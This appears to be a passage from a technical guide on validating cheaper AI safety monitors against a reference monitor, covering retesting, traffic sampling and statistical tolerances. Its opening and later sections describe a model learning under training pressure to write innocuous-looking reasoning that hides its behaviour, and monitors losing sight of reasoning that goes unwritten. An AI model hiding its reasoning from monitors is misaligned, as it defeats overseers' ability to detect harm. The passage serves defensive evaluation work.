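Training can also weaken the reference tool. According to thezvi, Anthropic's risk report discusses how training exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Such pressure may teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing its behaviour. If a monitor that reads this reasoning is the reference for a probe, the two may agree only because both miss what the model has learned to hide.

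It is safer to keep at least one monitor out of training and compare its results with those of the monitor used in training. Even then, the developer could weaken this check by repeatedly adjusting training until the separate monitor stopped raising alerts. If developers start using a monitor's output in training, the team should treat its earlier test results as out of date.

### Retesting and keeping the reference tool in use

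A test applies to a particular model, tool and kind of traffic. Before accepting a substitute, the team should list the changes that would require another test:

- a new model version, or further fine-tuning of the current one
- a large improvement in the model's capabilities, even if its behaviour seems unchanged
- a change to the substitute, its threshold or the layer it reads
- new languages, longer inputs or new tools for an AI agent
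- a newly discovered attack or a serious miss
- use of the monitor's output in training
- an unexplained rise or fall in the number of flags

The team can also state in advance which later models a result will cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. For a probe, the team could keep the scope fairly narrow, because even a small change to the model's activations may shift the probe's scores.

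The reference tool can also work less well on a new model. If the model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, as Lindsey reported of Claude Mythos 5.2, a monitor that reads its text may catch less. A substitute could then stay within two points of the monitor while both get worse, so the team needs to retest both tools on labelled cases.

Between tests, the team can run the reference tool on a random 1% of traffic, for about 1% of the cost of running it on all traffic. In a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the sample would contain about one harmful exchange a day. If the substitute's recall fell from 90% to 50%, its misses in the sample would rise from about one every ten days to one every two days, and the team would probably notice within a few weeks. If ten exchanges a day were harmful instead of 100, the team would need most of a year to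 notice.

A random sample would take too long to detect a small decline. At one harmful exchange a day, the team would need two and a half years to collect 930. The team could speed this up by running the reference tool on 20% of the exchanges that score just below the substitute's threshold and on 1% of the other unflagged exchanges. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each miss in the first group as five and each miss in the second as 100. It could also add known attacks to the traffic at regular intervals, which tests recall directly but only for attacks that someone has thought of.

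### Tolerances for triage, blocking and safety claims

In triage, a tool decides which transcripts people or a more expensive tool should review first. If those reviewers eventually read the rest, or check a good sample of the rest, a miss mainly causes delay. A tolerance of five points might then be reasonable, and about 150 harmful cases would be enough to test it if the tools disagree on 6% of them. But if nobody checks the unflagged transcripts, a miss is final, and the team should set the tolerance as strictly as it would for blocking.

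When a tool blocks exchanges automatically, a miss lets the harm happen and a false alarm turns away a legitimate user. A team might allow the replacement's detection rate to be one percentage point lower, tested on about 3,700 harmful cases, and allow a much smaller drop or none for the most serious harms. The team also needs a limit on false alarms, since each rise of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate blocks about 100 more harmless exchanges per million.

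A claim that a model is safe needs the strictest standard, because the team treats the absence of findings as evidence. When recall is high, a small loss of recall greatly weakens that evidence. If a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw before an audit, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.11% when the audit finds 99% of such flaws. When the audit finds 97%, the remaining chance is 0.33%, three times as high.

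Existing collections of flawed models are much too small to test an auditing tool this precisely. If two tools disagreed on 6% of AuditBench's 56 models, the smallest tolerance a team could test with 80% power would be about eight percentage points. Even an audit that found the flaw in all 56 could have a true miss rate of 5%. If an audit tends to find either every version of a behaviour or none, only the 14 different behaviours count, and the miss rate could be as high as 19%.

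A team can still use a cheaper tool to search for flaws, because it can check whatever flaws it finds. But it can't yet show that finding nothing with the cheaper tool is nearly as reassuring as finding nothing with the reference tool. If the safety claim depends on finding no flaws, the team should run the reference tool as well.
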